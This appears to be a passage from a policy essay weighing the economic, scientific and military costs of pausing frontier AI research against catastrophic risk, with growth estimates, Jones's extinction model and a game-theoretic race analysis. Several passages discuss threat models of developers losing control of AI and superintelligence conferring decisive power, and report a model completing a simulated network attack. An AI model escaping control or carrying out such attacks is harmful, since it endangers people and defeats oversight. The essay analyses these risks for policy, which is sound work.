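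McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, expect AI to bring benefits in defence, productivity, public services, health care and science, and argue that it would be foolish for the United States to accept binding constraints on the whole field. They contrast AI with nuclear weapons, where states had the clear goal of stopping the weapons from spreading. They also judged, in January 2025, that AI was unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats. Developers have since built much more capable models.

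The comparison between $1 billion and $100 billion is fair only if a ban on the dangerous uses would work. A ban might work for automated hiring or facial recognition, where the user is usually a business that regulators can inspect. It works much less well for hacking, because a model that can find software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for an attacker, who will ignore the ban. It doesn't work at all for loss of control, which could happen inside the developer's own offices before anyone has put the model to use. For hacking and loss of control, the government can't rely on the $1 billion ban, so it has to weigh the $100 billion against the harm itself.

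The example also oversimplifies, because nobody has the list of 100 uses when the research starts. GPT-3 surprised its own developers, and Hickey notes that GPT-4 could navigate a map and draw a picture using LaTeX, a typesetting language, though nobody had trained it to do either. Ministers therefore can't properly predict which benefits a research limit would sacrifice or which harms it would prevent.

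Some economists think this uncertainty is a reason to wait. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) showed that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology if its harms are hard to reverse, because a country can still collect a postponed benefit but can't undo a catastrophe. However, their result is about adoption and applies less well to research. A government that delays adoption can study the technology in the meantime, but one that delays research may learn little about a model that nobody has built.

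### How large a fall in risk would justify a delay?

A one-year delay is worth accepting when the fall in the probability of disaster, multiplied by the loss the disaster would cause, exceeds the benefit forgone:

fall in probability × loss > benefit forgone

If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, giving up $1 billion in benefits is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of the disaster by more than 0.01 percentage points, say from 5 per cent to just under 4.99 per cent. Giving up $100 billion is worthwhile only if the probability falls by more than 1 point, say from 5 per cent to below 4 per cent. A limit that sacrifices a hundred times as many uses must therefore lower the probability by a hundred times as much to be worthwhile, even though the danger is the same.

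The threshold also depends heavily on the size of the disaster. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) values the life of a 40-year-old American at around $10 million, so a loss of $10 trillion corresponds to about a million deaths. If the disaster killed all 340 million Americans, the loss would be $3.4 quadrillion at the same valuation, and reducing the disaster's probability by 0.003 percentage points would justify giving up $100 billion. This is a crude estimate, since economists derive the value of a life from what people will pay to avoid small risks. But it shows that the lost output is unlikely to deter anyone who takes extinction seriously from supporting a limit.

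Such a person has to show that the delay lowers the probability at all. It might not if safety researchers made no progress during the year or foreign rivals caught up. Someone who thinks the danger is a hoax, as Trump has called it, would expect no reduction and would refuse to give up even $1 billion.

### How much would a year's delay cost?

Economists disagree enormously about how much benefit a state would give up by accepting a limit. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, by Daron Acemoglu of MIT, gives the best-known low estimate. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. As he summarises it in Fortune's *MIT economist markets overestimated AI driven productivity gains* (2024), he expects AI to have a meaningful effect on only about 4.6 per cent of American tasks within a decade, and businesses gain about 14 per cent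 on average from using it. The result is a rise of 0.66 per cent in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) over ten years.

Arnon uses nearly the same method as Acemoglu and gets a figure more than twice as high. Acemoglu counted a task only if AI could do at least 90 per cent of it, whereas Arnon required only 50 per cent. That raises the exposed share of GDP from about 20 per cent to 40 per cent. Arnon assumes that businesses will eventually find it worthwhile to automate 23 per cent of the exposed tasks, saving 25 per cent of labour costs at first and 40 per cent in later decades. Allowing time for adoption, he estimates that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 per cent by 2035 and 3.7 per cent by 2075.

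Arnon acknowledges that he leaves out new products and any effect of AI on innovation. According to the theory of general-purpose technologies, most of the gain comes from these, so his estimate may be low, and the gains it omits are the reason governments care about the technology.

Other estimates are several times higher. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) cites Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 0.68 to 1.3 percentage points of extra growth a year for a decade. Goldman Sachs predicted a 7 per cent rise in global GDP over ten years, according to Walsh in *A new look at the economics of AI*. Anthropic's estimate of January 2026 was 1.8 points a year before adjustments and 0.7 to 1.2 after them, according to the blog post *AI Economics* (2026). Anthropic measured the speed-ups in conversations with Claude and found that people finished tasks 9 to 12 times as fast,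 compared with 1.2 to 1.6 times in the earlier randomised experiments that Acemoglu relied on. The models had improved since those experiments, but people also choose to bring Claude the tasks it does well, which would inflate Anthropic's figure.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) contains one of the highest estimates, about 20 per cent over ten years. It starts from experiments that measured how much faster consultants, data analysts and managers worked with better models. Extending that trend gives an average productivity gain of 175 per cent per task, which the paper multiplies by the share of tasks AI can automate (19.9 per cent) and by labour's share of costs (57 per cent). The calculation includes tasks that businesses won't find worth automating. If businesses automated only 23 per cent of the tasks that AI can do, as Arnon assumes, the estimate would fall to between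 4 and 5 per cent.

These estimates imply very different costs for a delay. If every gain arrives a year late, each year the country has only the gain it would have had the year before. Over ten years, the shortfalls add up to roughly the gain expected in the tenth year alone. The table shows this cost for a $30 trillion economy, about the size of America's, counting productivity gains as gains in output. The last column is again based on a disaster costing $10 trillion.

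| Estimate | Gain after ten years | Cost of a one-year delay | Fall in risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.66% | $0.2 trillion | 2 points |
| Arnon | 1.5% | $0.45 trillion | 4.5 points |
| Aghion and Bunel | about 7–14% | $2.1–4.2 trillion | 21–42 points |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | 20% | $6 trillion | 60 points |

The bottom rows, which seem to rule out a delay on almost any view of the risk, combine a very powerful technology with a disaster of fixed size. Jones points out that the AI that could transform living standards is also the AI most likely to threaten human survival. Someone who believes the 20 per cent figure should probably expect a disaster to cost far more than $10 trillion.

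Surveys put most economists nearer the top of the table. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that the median economist expected US growth of 2.5 per cent a year, somewhat above the roughly 2 per cent in typical official forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, the economists expected growth of 3.5 per cent a year by 2050 if AI outperforms people at many tasks by 2030, with an 80 per cent range from 1 to 7 per cent. The paper also found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

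Economists in the same survey expected $120 billion a year of federal spending on AI research and infrastructure to add 0.2 percentage points to annual growth by 2030. They expected the same gain from retraining workers whose jobs AI threatens. If they are right, a government could offset some of the growth lost to a research limit with ordinary policies.

### Weak links

Many growth economists expect modest gains because they think production depends on its weakest links. A hospital with instant diagnoses still needs nurses and beds. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, express this as an elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If AI made the tasks that account for a share *s* of GDP infinitely productive, output would be multiplied by

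(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of US GDP. If σ is one half, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2 per cent. Jones and Tonetti put all cognitive work at a third of GDP and prefer a σ of 0.3. With those values, infinite productivity in all cognitive work would raise GDP by about 18 per cent.

They also simulated growth over the coming decades. If automation continues at the pace of the past 70 years, growth reaches 2.5 per cent by 2075. If the whole economy comes to resemble the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. These numbers are preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks industries had automated in the past, a step they call "heroic".

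*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap between the two camps to weak links. Economists also disagree among themselves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. But Jones expects only modest effects on growth for the next decade or two, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

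Weak links strengthen the case for delay in one respect, because gains in output come only after people have automated nearly every link in the chain, while an attacker needs to break only one. Jones's examples are someone using AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. If the harms can arrive years before most of the benefits, an early delay gives up relatively little benefit and may prevent a good deal of harm.

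### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, each year of running advanced AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. He says that the risk figures are "completely made up", since his aim is to find out what the answer depends on. Society should keep running the AI as long as

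δ × v(c) ≤ g

where δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth rate, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts consumption at about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6. One more year of AI then costs 0.01 × 6 = 0.06 and brings a benefit of 0.10, which makes it worth running. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, the cost would be 0.12, and society should never start.

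As people grow richer, the value of an extra year of life relative to extra consumption, v, rises. At a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent, society should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people consume more. If consumption, c, is 1 today and γ is 1, then v = 6 + ln(c), and consumption has to grow about 55-fold before v reaches 10. That takes 40 years, during which the chance of extinction adds up to about one in three. If γ is 2, then v = 7c − 1, and v reaches 10 once consumption has grown by 57 per cent. Society should then stop after four and a half years, during which the chance of extinction adds up to 4 per cent.

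In a second version, society faces a single gamble when it adopts AI. The table shows the largest one-off chance of extinction that Jones finds worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In Jones's model, when γ is 2 or 3, consumption can raise a person's well-being only up to a certain level, so even unlimited wealth justifies only a little more risk. Longer lives justify much more, because both the risk and the benefit are then measured in lives. This may be why medical benefits carry so much weight in the political argument. Even Casar, who wants a pause, made allowance for medical breakthroughs.

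The model also predicts that countries will disagree about how much risk to accept. Extra consumption is worth more to people in poor countries, so they should accept more risk than people in rich countries. A treaty that suits the United States might therefore seem like a bad deal to a government trying to end poverty.

Caring more about future generations can raise or lower the risk a society should accept from AI. The society should accept less risk if AI doesn't lengthen lives, because it has more to lose. If AI does lengthen lives, many more people benefit, and in one of Jones's examples the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent, which is hard to take as practical advice. Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, and concedes that many people would disagree.

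For a government considering a pause, the model's most important omission is the option to delay. Society in the model either adopts AI or doesn't, but Jones notes that it may be best to wait until safety research has lowered the risk. Tom Houlden added pauses to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*. In August 2025 he reported an error in his original code, and in the corrected version some pause is optimal in certain cases. This result is modest, but it means the model does not support a general presumption against waiting.

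### Keeping today's models in use

Supporters of limits can reasonably reply to the argument from breadth that a limit on frontier research leaves existing models in use. A country keeps the benefits of those models and waits only for what better ones would add. If half of the $100 billion in the example comes from existing models, a year's delay costs $50 billion, and the limit needs to reduce risk by only 0.5 points, rather than 1, to justify that cost.

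The adoption figures support this reply. Executives who use AI for an hour and a half a week could get much more out of the models they already have. Arnon's estimate also depends mainly on businesses adopting AI tools, and only partly on the tools improving. If savings on labour costs stayed at 25 per cent instead of rising to 40, and his other assumptions held, about five-eighths of the long-run gain would remain.

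But the gains that survive are mostly on tasks that AI can already do. Jones and Tonetti calculated that 87 per cent of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, even if the machines for the tasks already automated had kept improving. A frontier limit is less severe, because businesses could still apply existing models to new tasks. Over decades, however, a growing share of the remaining tasks would be ones that existing models can't do. The reply is therefore much stronger for a one-year delay than for a permanent cap.

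A pause without an end date falls in between. If each year costs $50 billion, a ten-year pause costs $500 billion and must reduce risk by 5 percentage points to be worth it. Developers might fix the most obvious safety problems in the first year and add very little in the ninth. A government that agrees to pause until some condition is met can't know in advance how much the pause will cost or how much it will reduce risk.

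Limits can also reduce the value of existing models. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research that makes AI cheaper to run, so hospitals and small firms that can't afford today's prices might have to wait longer to use it. Businesses may put off building products around a model if they no longer expect a better one, though some might welcome a year's pause that gave them time to reorganise their work around the current technology.

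Half the dollar benefit may not be half of what people care about, either. In Jones's optimistic scenario, AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, which would prevent 1.7 million deaths a year in a country of 340 million people. If that were delayed by a year, the people who died in the meantime would not benefit from the later cures. But existing models might help to find some of those cures anyway, and new medicines would still need years of trials whether or not research on models had paused.

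## Why do governments treat scientific advance as national power?

Governments fund AI research largely in the hope of new inventions, which most estimates of AI's effect on growth leave out. They also expect discoveries to make their country safer and more powerful than its rivals. American officials argued this decades before foundation models existed.

### Science as capital

In November 1944, President Roosevelt asked Vannevar Bush, the engineer in charge of America's wartime research, how the government should support science in peacetime. Bush replied in *Science—the Endless Frontier* (1945) that scientific progress was essential to national security, better health, more jobs and a higher standard of living.

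Bush's examples came from the war. The army's death rate from disease had fallen from 14.1 per thousand in the First World War to 0.6 in the Second. New scientific techniques had helped to beat Germany's submarines, by a margin he called "dangerously small". He wanted public money for basic research in universities because he regarded such research as "scientific capital" that industry and the armed forces drew on. Tufts Now (2025), the news site of his former university, quotes his warning that a nation relying on others for basic knowledge would be "weak in its competitive position in world trade".

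Recent history didn't entirely support that warning. The United States had become the world's largest industrial economy while importing much of its basic science from Europe. Bush answered that the country could no longer depend on Europe as a major source. But a country that can use other people's discoveries loses less by coming second than he suggested, at least while those people keep publishing. Bush himself favored releasing most wartime secrets and increasing scientific exchange between countries.

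In his report, Bush thought the number of trained scientists set the "real ceiling" on how much new knowledge a country could produce and apply. Training a scientist from the start of college to a doctorate took at least six years, and because of the war, about 150,000 fewer students had graduated in science and technology. If a model can do part of a researcher's job, a government can raise that ceiling by building data centres as well as by training students. An official who accepts Bush's reasoning will therefore see a cap on foundation models as something like a cap on the number of scientists.

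By the time Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950, the Atomic Energy Commission, the National Institutes of Health and the Office of Naval Research had expanded their own research, former NSF director France Córdova writes in a foreword to Bush's report. American science has had nuclear, medical and military sponsors ever since, and each would lose something under a limit on research.

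### The Genesis Mission and its counterparts

Trump applied Bush's argument to AI in November 2025, when he launched the Genesis Mission, a programme led by the Department of Energy. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), describes a "race for global technology dominance" and compares the effort with the Manhattan Project. It directs the department to build a platform of supercomputers, AI models and automated laboratories, and to train models on the government's scientific data. *Trump Executive Order Launches AI 'Genesis Mission'* (Hendrix, 2025) notes that the White House had already called such data a "national strategic asset".

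The Genesis Mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American research (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation*, 2025) within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). By contrast, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that American research productivity had been falling by about 5 per cent a year since the 1930s, so the country had to keep adding researchers just to sustain its growth.

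Doubling in ten years means growth of about 7.2 per cent a year. If a pause stopped all of that growth for one year, American science would be nearly 7 per cent less productive than planned in every later year, much as if one researcher in 15 had left. A limit on frontier models would reduce productivity by less than that, because part of the expected gain depends on other work, such as preparing existing datasets for AI, that could continue through a pause. In FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, Darío Gil, who runs the mission, says this preparation will still take a "huge amount of effort".

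Around 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the programme, and companies have committed another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help. In October 2026, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reported a total of 297 projects in the first year.

Congress has been less enthusiastic. Both chambers rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. According to Zhang, Gil has also had to deny reports that his office is diverting other research money to the mission. Legislators may want American dominance in AI but be unwilling to spend that much on it. Bush was asking for a new agency and Gil is asking for a bigger budget, so both had reason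 to present science as a matter of national power.

China's State Council described AI as a "strategic technology" in its 2017 development plan, which aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The council's "AI Plus" policy of 2025 lists science first among the fields for AI and calls for faster progress "from 0 to 1", meaning original discoveries. It also sets a target for smart devices and AI agents to reach 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

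The European Commission published a strategy for AI in science in October 2025 to make Europe a hub for "AI-driven scientific innovation". It plans to pool computing power, data and researchers through a virtual institute called RAISE, and set aside €600 million from the EU's research budget to give scientists more access to computing. The Commission writes less about dominance than Washington does, but a cap on research would still conflict with its programme.

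### Two theories of technology and power

These programmes are based on the assumption that a lead in science becomes a lead in power. Scholars disagree about how that happens, and how much a state would lose by accepting a limit on research depends heavily on which explanation is right.

One theory focuses on leading sectors, the new and fast-growing industries of a period. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary of it, that a great power has historically become dominant "through a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". The first country to innovate in these sectors earns unusually high profits until others can imitate it, and can spend them on further research and its armed forces.

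Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks this theory misreads history. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the biggest gains go to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely, wherever the key inventions were made. Spreading it takes decades and many people with ordinary engineering skills.

One of Ding's cases is the rivalry between Germany and the United States before the First World War. Germany dominated chemicals, then a leading sector, and its companies made around nine-tenths of the world's synthetic dyes. Yet the United States became the leading economy despite trailing in much of basic science. Ding attributes this to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American manufacturers used to make sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. Germany had outstanding scientists, but the United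 States had more mechanical engineers who could put the new machines to work, partly because of its technical schools and common standards for parts such as screws.

America also had a huge domestic market and plenty of raw materials, and a few historical cases can't fully separate these causes. In a podcast transcript published by the think tank ECIPE (2025), Ding says that in his chapter on Britain he asks only how technology gave the country its economic lead, if technology was what mattered, and doesn't offer an overall explanation of why it became a great power.

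### What the theories imply for a limit

On the leading-sector view, the cost of a limit depends on whether it makes a country lose first place. Suppose frontier AI earns $500 billion in profits a year, of which the leading country keeps 60 per cent and the runner-up 20 per cent. If the leader were six months ahead and paused alone for a year, it would fall to second and lose $200 billion a year for as long as it stayed there. If it were two years ahead, it would keep first place and the pause would cost it much less. Officials who aren't sure how large their lead is will fear the larger loss.

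Ding writes about economic history, so applying his theory to a pause is an inference. In a simple version of the theory, a country's gain from AI is the quality of its models multiplied by the share of work in which people use them. The table shows four ways the next year might go, starting from a quality of 1 and a share of 10 per cent.

| What the country does | Quality of models | Share of work | Gain |
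|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 10% | 10 |
| Pauses research and spreads current models | 1.0 | 15% | 15 |
| Improves models without spreading them | 1.3 | 10% | 13 |
| Does both | 1.3 | 15% | 19.5 |

The country that pauses and works on adoption does better than one that only improves its models. But it still gives up 4.5 points compared with doing both, so a pause has a downside even under Ding's theory. The loss grows with adoption. If people already used AI in 60 per cent of work, the same improvement in quality would add 18 points.

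If the leading-sector view is right, a pause does the most harm early, while companies are still competing for the new industry, but if Ding is right, an early pause does relatively little harm. American executives still make little use of AI, so a government could make up for some of the lost research by helping businesses use existing AI.

A lead is also worth less if a country can't keep it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, warned the White House in 2025 that huge investments in AI would count for much less if adversaries could easily steal the resulting models. It wanted better security, which would make a lead last longer, so a country would lose more by giving it up.

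Ding's history may be a poor guide if AI can produce power without spreading through the economy. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) imagines a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million each assigned to military strategy, weapons research and intelligence. A state could use such a data centre without waiting for thousands of factories to reorganise. He thinks a country three years behind could resemble medieval swordsmen facing US Marines of the Second World War.

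Amodei runs a company that would build such a system, and he offers no calculation to support his analogy with swordsmen. A state with a virtual weapons designer would still need factories to make the weapons. But if AI comes to do most research by itself, the number of skilled human engineers would matter less than it did in Ding's cases, and the leading-sector view would become more plausible.

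### What AI has added to research

IFP told the White House that "a new age of scientific discovery" was within reach. Results from 2025 and 2026 show real progress, but other scientists found several claims overstated.

Mathematics has some of the clearest results, because experts can check a proof line by line. In July 2025 a Google model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and the organisers awarded it a gold-medal score. OpenAI announced the same score for one of its models, based on marking by former medallists it had recruited. The problems were new, but the people who wrote them already knew the solutions.

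Research problems cause more arguments about credit. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, called this a misrepresentation. He had marked the problems as open because he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers, which is useful to mathematicians but different from solving an open problem.

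A stronger case followed in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 produced a proof for another problem on Bloom's list. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved it more or less autonomously, though people had given some feedback on a first attempt and similar results already existed. A second AI system translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people still have to decide whether the statement matches the original question, and Erdős's wording of this problem was ambiguous.

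A month later, a group of mathematicians published ten questions from their own unpublished research, so models could not look up the answers in the literature. OpenAI initially thought six of its model's proofs were probably right, but withdrew one after experts examined it. A plausible proof with a hidden mistake can take up days of a specialist's time, so the value of AI proofs depends on how many people or programs can check them. Developers have released stronger models since then.

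Biologists usually check an explanation by experiment. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years working out how certain pieces of DNA move between species of bacteria. Before publishing the answer, they put the question to Google's "AI co-scientist", a system built on the Gemini model, and within two days it ranked their explanation first. *New Scientist* later reported that the system had been given an earlier paper by the team that contained a key part of the answer. The system had still put the parts of the answer together, but this was a smaller achievement than it first seemed.

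Google and Yale University reported a more independent result in October 2025. Their model predicted that a drug called silmitasertib would make some tumours more visible to the immune system under certain conditions, and laboratory tests on human cells supported the prediction. Such tests are an early step towards a treatment. Rentosertib, a drug for scarred lungs that Insilico Medicine designed with AI, is further along in testing. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, lung capacity rose slightly in those on the highest dose and fell in those on a placebo. The trial lasted only 12 weeks, and larger trials will have to confirm the result.

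Amodei says a medicine usually takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation. He proposes reforms such as letting AI simulations replace some animal tests. If a government paused frontier research for a year but also cut a year from approval, many new medicines could reach patients as soon as they would have without the pause, though supporters of rapid progress would prefer the reform alone.

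### Military value

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg write that an independent, cutting-edge AI capability will be essential for any great power. They link this to the rapidly growing investment in AI by the United States and China. The spending shows that both governments believe AI is essential to their power, though they could be wrong.

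The Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy already listed uses well away from the battlefield. The Pentagon wanted AI to help commanders understand a situation and make decisions, to predict when equipment would need repair, to manage supplies and to speed up routine office work. Much of this is ordinary administration on a vast scale. If software predicts which helicopter part will fail, a maintenance crew can order a replacement in advance, and the military can keep more aircraft flying without buying new ones.

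Language models also have military value because so much military work consists of reading and writing. Intelligence agencies collect more reports, intercepted messages and images than analysts can examine. A model can translate and summarise this material and point out where two reports conflict. Planners can use it to compare courses of action or look for weaknesses in a draft. These uses rely on the same general abilities that companies pay for, so a limit that spared commercial models would also preserve much of the military value, and a strict limit would reduce both commercial and military value.

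In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, issued a strategy for an "AI-first" force. He wanted the armed forces to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and told officials to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Under that policy, a pause in frontier research would affect the Pentagon almost at once.

A government might gain less from each new model than it hopes. IFP reported in 2025 that poor reliability was holding back military use, because models behaved unexpectedly in unfamiliar settings and nobody could properly inspect how they reached decisions. Research on those problems could make current models more useful to the armed forces during a pause. However, a regulator would have trouble separating reliability research from capabilities research, since an agent that makes fewer mistakes is also more capable.

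Some of the best public evidence that foundation models have strategic value comes from cyber operations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported in December 2025 that models could complete about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from just over 10 per cent in early 2024. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result is weaker evidence of how the model would perform against a well-guarded network.

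Amodei argues that Mythos proved that AI models are now tools of "global and national strategic consequence". Defenders can use these models too, and AI may eventually help engineers prove mathematically that a program is free of certain kinds of bugs. IFP notes that one such proof, for the core of a small operating system called seL4, took five years by hand. It wants the government to fund AI that would make such proofs practical for power grids and other critical systems.

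A pause could help defenders too. If no stronger model appeared for a year, companies and ministries would have that year to fix the flaws that current models can find. But the pause only works if attackers don't get stronger models meanwhile, and a defence ministry that doubts this will want to get the next model first.

### Could specialised systems replace general ones?

Supporters of a limit can offer governments a compromise in which developers stop making general models more capable but keep building specialised systems for science. Their best example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence but can't write malicious software or plan a military campaign. Finding a protein's shape in a laboratory can take months, and AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Two of its developers shared the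 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

Such systems also tend to need far less computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimates that AlphaFold 2 took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, less than a three-thousandth of the 10²⁵ threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. Evo 2, a much larger model trained on DNA, has 40 billion parameters, or weights, and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. A common rule of thumb multiplies those two figures by six, which gives

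6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is also below the bill's threshold. MIRI's draft treaty has a lower cap, 10²⁴, and Evo 2 would need an exception.

Some of the government's projects fit the compromise. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* lists work on enzymes, RNA structures, fusion, rare-earth elements and quantum magnets, most of which seems suited to specialised systems. But three of the 12 projects aim to write and improve scientific software or to help people operate complex machines, which general models do well. Trump's order likewise calls for both specialised foundation models and AI agents that can test hypotheses and automate research.

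AlphaFold also had advantages that are rare in other fields. Biologists had spent decades measuring protein structures and putting them in a public database, and they ran a regular contest that showed which prediction methods worked. For RNA, by contrast, one of the new Genesis projects will expand the database of structures fivefold just to have enough training data. A specialised system answers a question that someone has already defined and collected data for, whereas a general model can help a scientist choose the question, find the relevant papers and write the analysis code.

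In mathematics, general models have overtaken specialised ones on a prominent test. Google's entry for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad combined two specialised systems, which reached a silver-medal score after experts had translated the problems into formal language. The systems took three days to solve one of the problems. A year later, a general model won gold, reading the problems in English and finishing within the contest's limit of four and a half hours.

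General and specialised systems also share parts. Google and Yale built the model behind the silmitasertib prediction from Gemma, a family of general language models. AlphaEvolve, a system Google announced in 2025, uses Gemini to propose and improve computer programs. It found a way to multiply certain small grids of numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, and Google also used it to cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. A regulator who allowed AlphaEvolve as a scientific tool would therefore also be allowing AI to speed up AI development.

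Under a limit, researchers could still connect today's general models to new specialised systems and adapt them with better data. This would probably preserve much of the progress in protein design and materials, where specialised models are the main tools, but less in mathematics, software and any project that depends on agents working alone for days. A science ministry might accept such a limit for a year or two, but a defence ministry would find that much harder, because general models have most to offer in intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations.

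Specialised systems also carry dangers. A model that might help design useful proteins might also help design a toxin, so Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. Governments that adopted the compromise would still need separate rules for biology.

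## Why does the position of other states discourage restraint?

A defence ministry could wait longer for its next model if it knew that its rivals were waiting too. Officials who cite the race with China sometimes mean that they don't trust Beijing to stop, and sometimes that they would want to carry on even if it did. The two objections call for different remedies, as a small game with invented numbers shows.

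### A game between two states

Two states each decide whether to restrain frontier research or race, without knowing the other's decision. If both restrain, each gets 8 points. If both race, each gets 4, since they take more risk and neither ends up far ahead. A state that restrains alone gets 0. People disagree most about what a state gets if it races alone.

| What one state does | Its payoff if the other restrains | Its payoff if the other races |
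|---|---|---|
| Restrains | 8 | 0 |
| Races | 10 or 7 | 4 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. For example, if the other state restrains itself, racing might be worth 10 points and restraint 8. If the other state races, racing might be worth 4 and restraint 0. Both states therefore race and get 4 points each, although both would prefer the 8 they would get if both restrained themselves. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong that disputes the comparison, people who argue that someone else will build the technology if we don't are treating the race as this game. Trust can't solve a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that is certain of its rival's restraint still gains 2 points by racing. An agreement therefore has to make cheating less rewarding.

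Now suppose racing alone pays only 7, because a lone racer could lose control of what it builds and suffer along with everyone else. Let *p* be the probability that the other state restrains. The expected payoffs are

restrain: 8*p*

race: 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 + 3*p*

Restraint has the higher expected payoff when 8*p* > 4 + 3*p*, or *p* > 0.8. (With a payoff of 10, the condition would be 8*p* > 4 + 6*p*, or *p* > 2, which is impossible.) Mutual restraint can hold if each state is more than 80 per cent sure that the other will show restraint. At 70 per cent, the expected payoff is 5.6 for restraint and 6.1 for racing, so two governments that both want mutual restraint will race anyway. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. It is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that any change that solves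 a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt.

A government's beliefs about the prize and the danger determine whether it puts 10 or 7 in that cell. Suppose a lone racer gets 10 if it keeps control of its AI and 0 if it doesn't. Racing alone is then worth less than 8 once the chance of losing control exceeds 20 per cent, and it is worth 7 at 30 per cent. If the government scores loss of control at −40, because extinction is much worse than defeat, racing alone is worth less than 8 once the chance exceeds 4 per cent. A government that considers the danger a hoax will still value racing alone at 10. Amodei made a similar point to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, when he said that both sides would have good reason to continue "absent very strong evidence of danger".

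### How bad would losing control have to be?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. It starts from the racers' own premise that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. If so, a rival would have reason to attack the project's data centres before it was finished. Such an advantage would also require an extremely fast jump in capability, which is when developers would be most likely to lose control. And whoever ran the system would have as much power over their own country as over its enemies, which would threaten the democracy the project was meant to defend.

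A state might still race to build superintelligence even if it understands the danger. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of the superintelligence it is about to build. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China builds one. It considers coming under China's power just as bad as losing control, so it builds. But an agreement that cut the risk from China below 10 per cent would reverse the decision, even if American officials cared only about their own country's survival.

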